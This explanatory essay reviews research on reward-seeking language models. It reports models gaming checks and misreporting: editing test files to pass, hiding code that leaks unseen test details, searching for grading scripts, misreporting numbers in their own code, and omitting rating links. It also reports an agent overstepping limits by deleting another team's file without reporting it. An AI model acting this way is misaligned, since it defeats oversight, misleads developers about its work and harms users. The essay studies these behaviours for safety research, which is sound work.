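Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to reward-hack by rewarding them for passing unit tests without checking how. The models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured both models with the list-building style and averaged the grader's gap over the other three parties. With the hacking training, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

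The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the first model, at least, seems to have learned something broader than a trick with test files. The 33 points come from a model that OpenAI had already released, so some tendency to follow the grader is not limited to unfinished checkpoints.

The o3 checkpoints are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as a side effect. They are much weaker evidence about the released o3, which had safety training and followed the hint less often in the toy environment. In the discussion of that environment, one of its creators says the biggest question is how much safety training removed the tendency and how much it only masked it. The evidence for an increase also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The gap compares only the parties in the documents, so something else, such as OpenAI's published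 rules for its models, could have more influence than the grader.

### Other explanations for following the grader

The late checkpoint might be better at remembering the documents. It referred to them more often in its reasoning, almost always to the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check can't completely rule out better recall as part of the cause.

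Another possibility is that the documents about the grader are more believable. A grader could plausibly check for single quotation marks, but it would be strange for OpenAI's leadership to care about them. If later checkpoints were more sensitive to this difference, the gap could rise without any change in their goals. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic, but by less than a point on a 20-point scale for every party. This small drop is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a model's explicit rating may not reflect how deeply it absorbed a document.

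Programming is also more closely connected with graders than with company leaders. A later checkpoint that thought harder about code might think of the grader's preferences first. Højmark and colleagues haven't tested this, which one could do by setting the grader against Python's official style guide. However, many of their tasks put the code inside a moral conflict, and the average trend appears there too.

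Replies to the paper suggest that the training tasks contain strong grading cues. A coding task often comes with unit tests, and an instruction such as "solve this correctly" resembles an exam question. Language models learn about tests and exams in pre-training. If thinking about the grader helps a model score well, reinforcement learning will strengthen that thinking.

This seems more like an explanation of where reward-seeking comes from than an alternative to it. But it would affect how widely the behaviour spreads. A model that needs such cues might follow the grader when it writes code and the user when it plans a holiday. Højmark and colleagues allow for this, since they treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular range of tasks.

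Other evidence comes from inside models and doesn't depend on planted documents. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval, but here that awareness affected what the model did.

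### Wanting reward and using it

Even a model that clearly follows its grader may have one of several goals. It may want approval for its own sake, or because models that score badly get retrained. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish these goals, because a model with either one would do what it believes the grader rewards.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a wider family of goals plausible. Models with these goals seek influence through deployment, or something that leads closely to it. In training, the same actions may both earn reward and get a model deployed.

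One commenter on the toy environment argued that a model with a secret long-term plan would be foolish to reveal itself by taking such an obvious hint, so the late checkpoint probably just wanted reward. One of the environment's creators replied that capabilities training had given the model little reason to hide its behaviour, and that a model that wanted power could have picked up the same habit because going straight for the reward worked so well in training. The creator also said that the model's reasoning was often too convoluted to show why it acted as it did. That seems right, so the test is better evidence that the model followed reward than that it wanted nothing else.

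### How often current models cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that allow specification gaming, or scoring well in unintended ways. In one, a customer service agent must send each customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often when the customer is angry. In another, an agent that sorts email can hide a message recommending a better email assistant.

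Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Comparing open models before and after reinforcement learning is more informative. In four such pairs, this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

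Explicit instructions not to use the exploit helped every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed anyway. They almost eliminated invalid sales in a sales task but helped less when one of a program's tests expected a wrong answer. A developer would have to know about the exploit to forbid it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

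Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. Their gaming rates therefore don't measure reward-seeking directly.

Cheating was still common in mid-2026. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

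By December, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were doing much better. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan with 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

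### Why less cheating doesn't reveal the goal

The improvement is valuable whatever its cause, since users keep their files either way. But a low rate of shortcuts is consistent with at least two goals. A model that aims to do the task will refuse the shortcut, and so will a model that aims for reward and recognises that it is being tested for cheating.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%.

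A reward-seeker would respond this way if it took the line to mean the grader punishes cheating. But a model that follows instructions might do the same if it had been unsure whether the shortcut was allowed and took the line as a sign that it wasn't. The experiment shows that the new model used the information, but not which of these goals it had. Finding out would require a case where the model believes the grader rewards something the developers don't want, as in Højmark and colleagues' method.

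Tests built as traps may also miss other kinds of cheating. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of peralice's traps, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark and sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code. The work was done in a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

Asking models about their behaviour doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and less than half the time described it as wrong. Some said their actions were allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

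### How the results compare with the magic box

Cohen's magic-box argument distinguishes a distal model (the number on the box) from a proximal one (what the camera records). For a language model, these correspond roughly to what the developers want and what the grader rewards. When Højmark and colleagues made the developers' wishes and the grader's rewards conflict, the o3 checkpoints often followed the grader, and did so more after further reinforcement learning, as Cohen's argument broadly predicts.

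However, Cohen's agent ran an experiment with a sheet of paper, whereas the o3 checkpoints only read about graders and, when tested, received no reward that could have confirmed what they had read. A language model can apparently acquire something like the proximal model from text alone, but the results don't show that it would run the experiment itself.

Outside these tests, some models have behaved more like the capable agent Cohen expects, which actively gathers information about how its work will be scored. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints sometimes searched for the grading script and read it. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about tests the model couldn't see.

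The models also did not pursue the goal Cohen fears, which is to secure the reward signal against everyone who might interrupt it. Writing a list comprehension because the grader rewards it satisfies the grader's criteria without interfering with the scoring process. Editing a test file does interfere with that process, so it is closer to covering the camera.

The o3 checkpoints fit Alex Turner's account of how language models might come to prioritise reward after reading about it. But he also predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't make a system reliably choose reward over the task. The number test bears on this prediction, since answering 4 to a request for an odd number achieves nothing except a possible reward. The late checkpoint's behaviour in that test counts against the prediction, although the released o3 followed the hint less often. The broken promises don't test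 it, because the agent broke its promise in order to finish the task.
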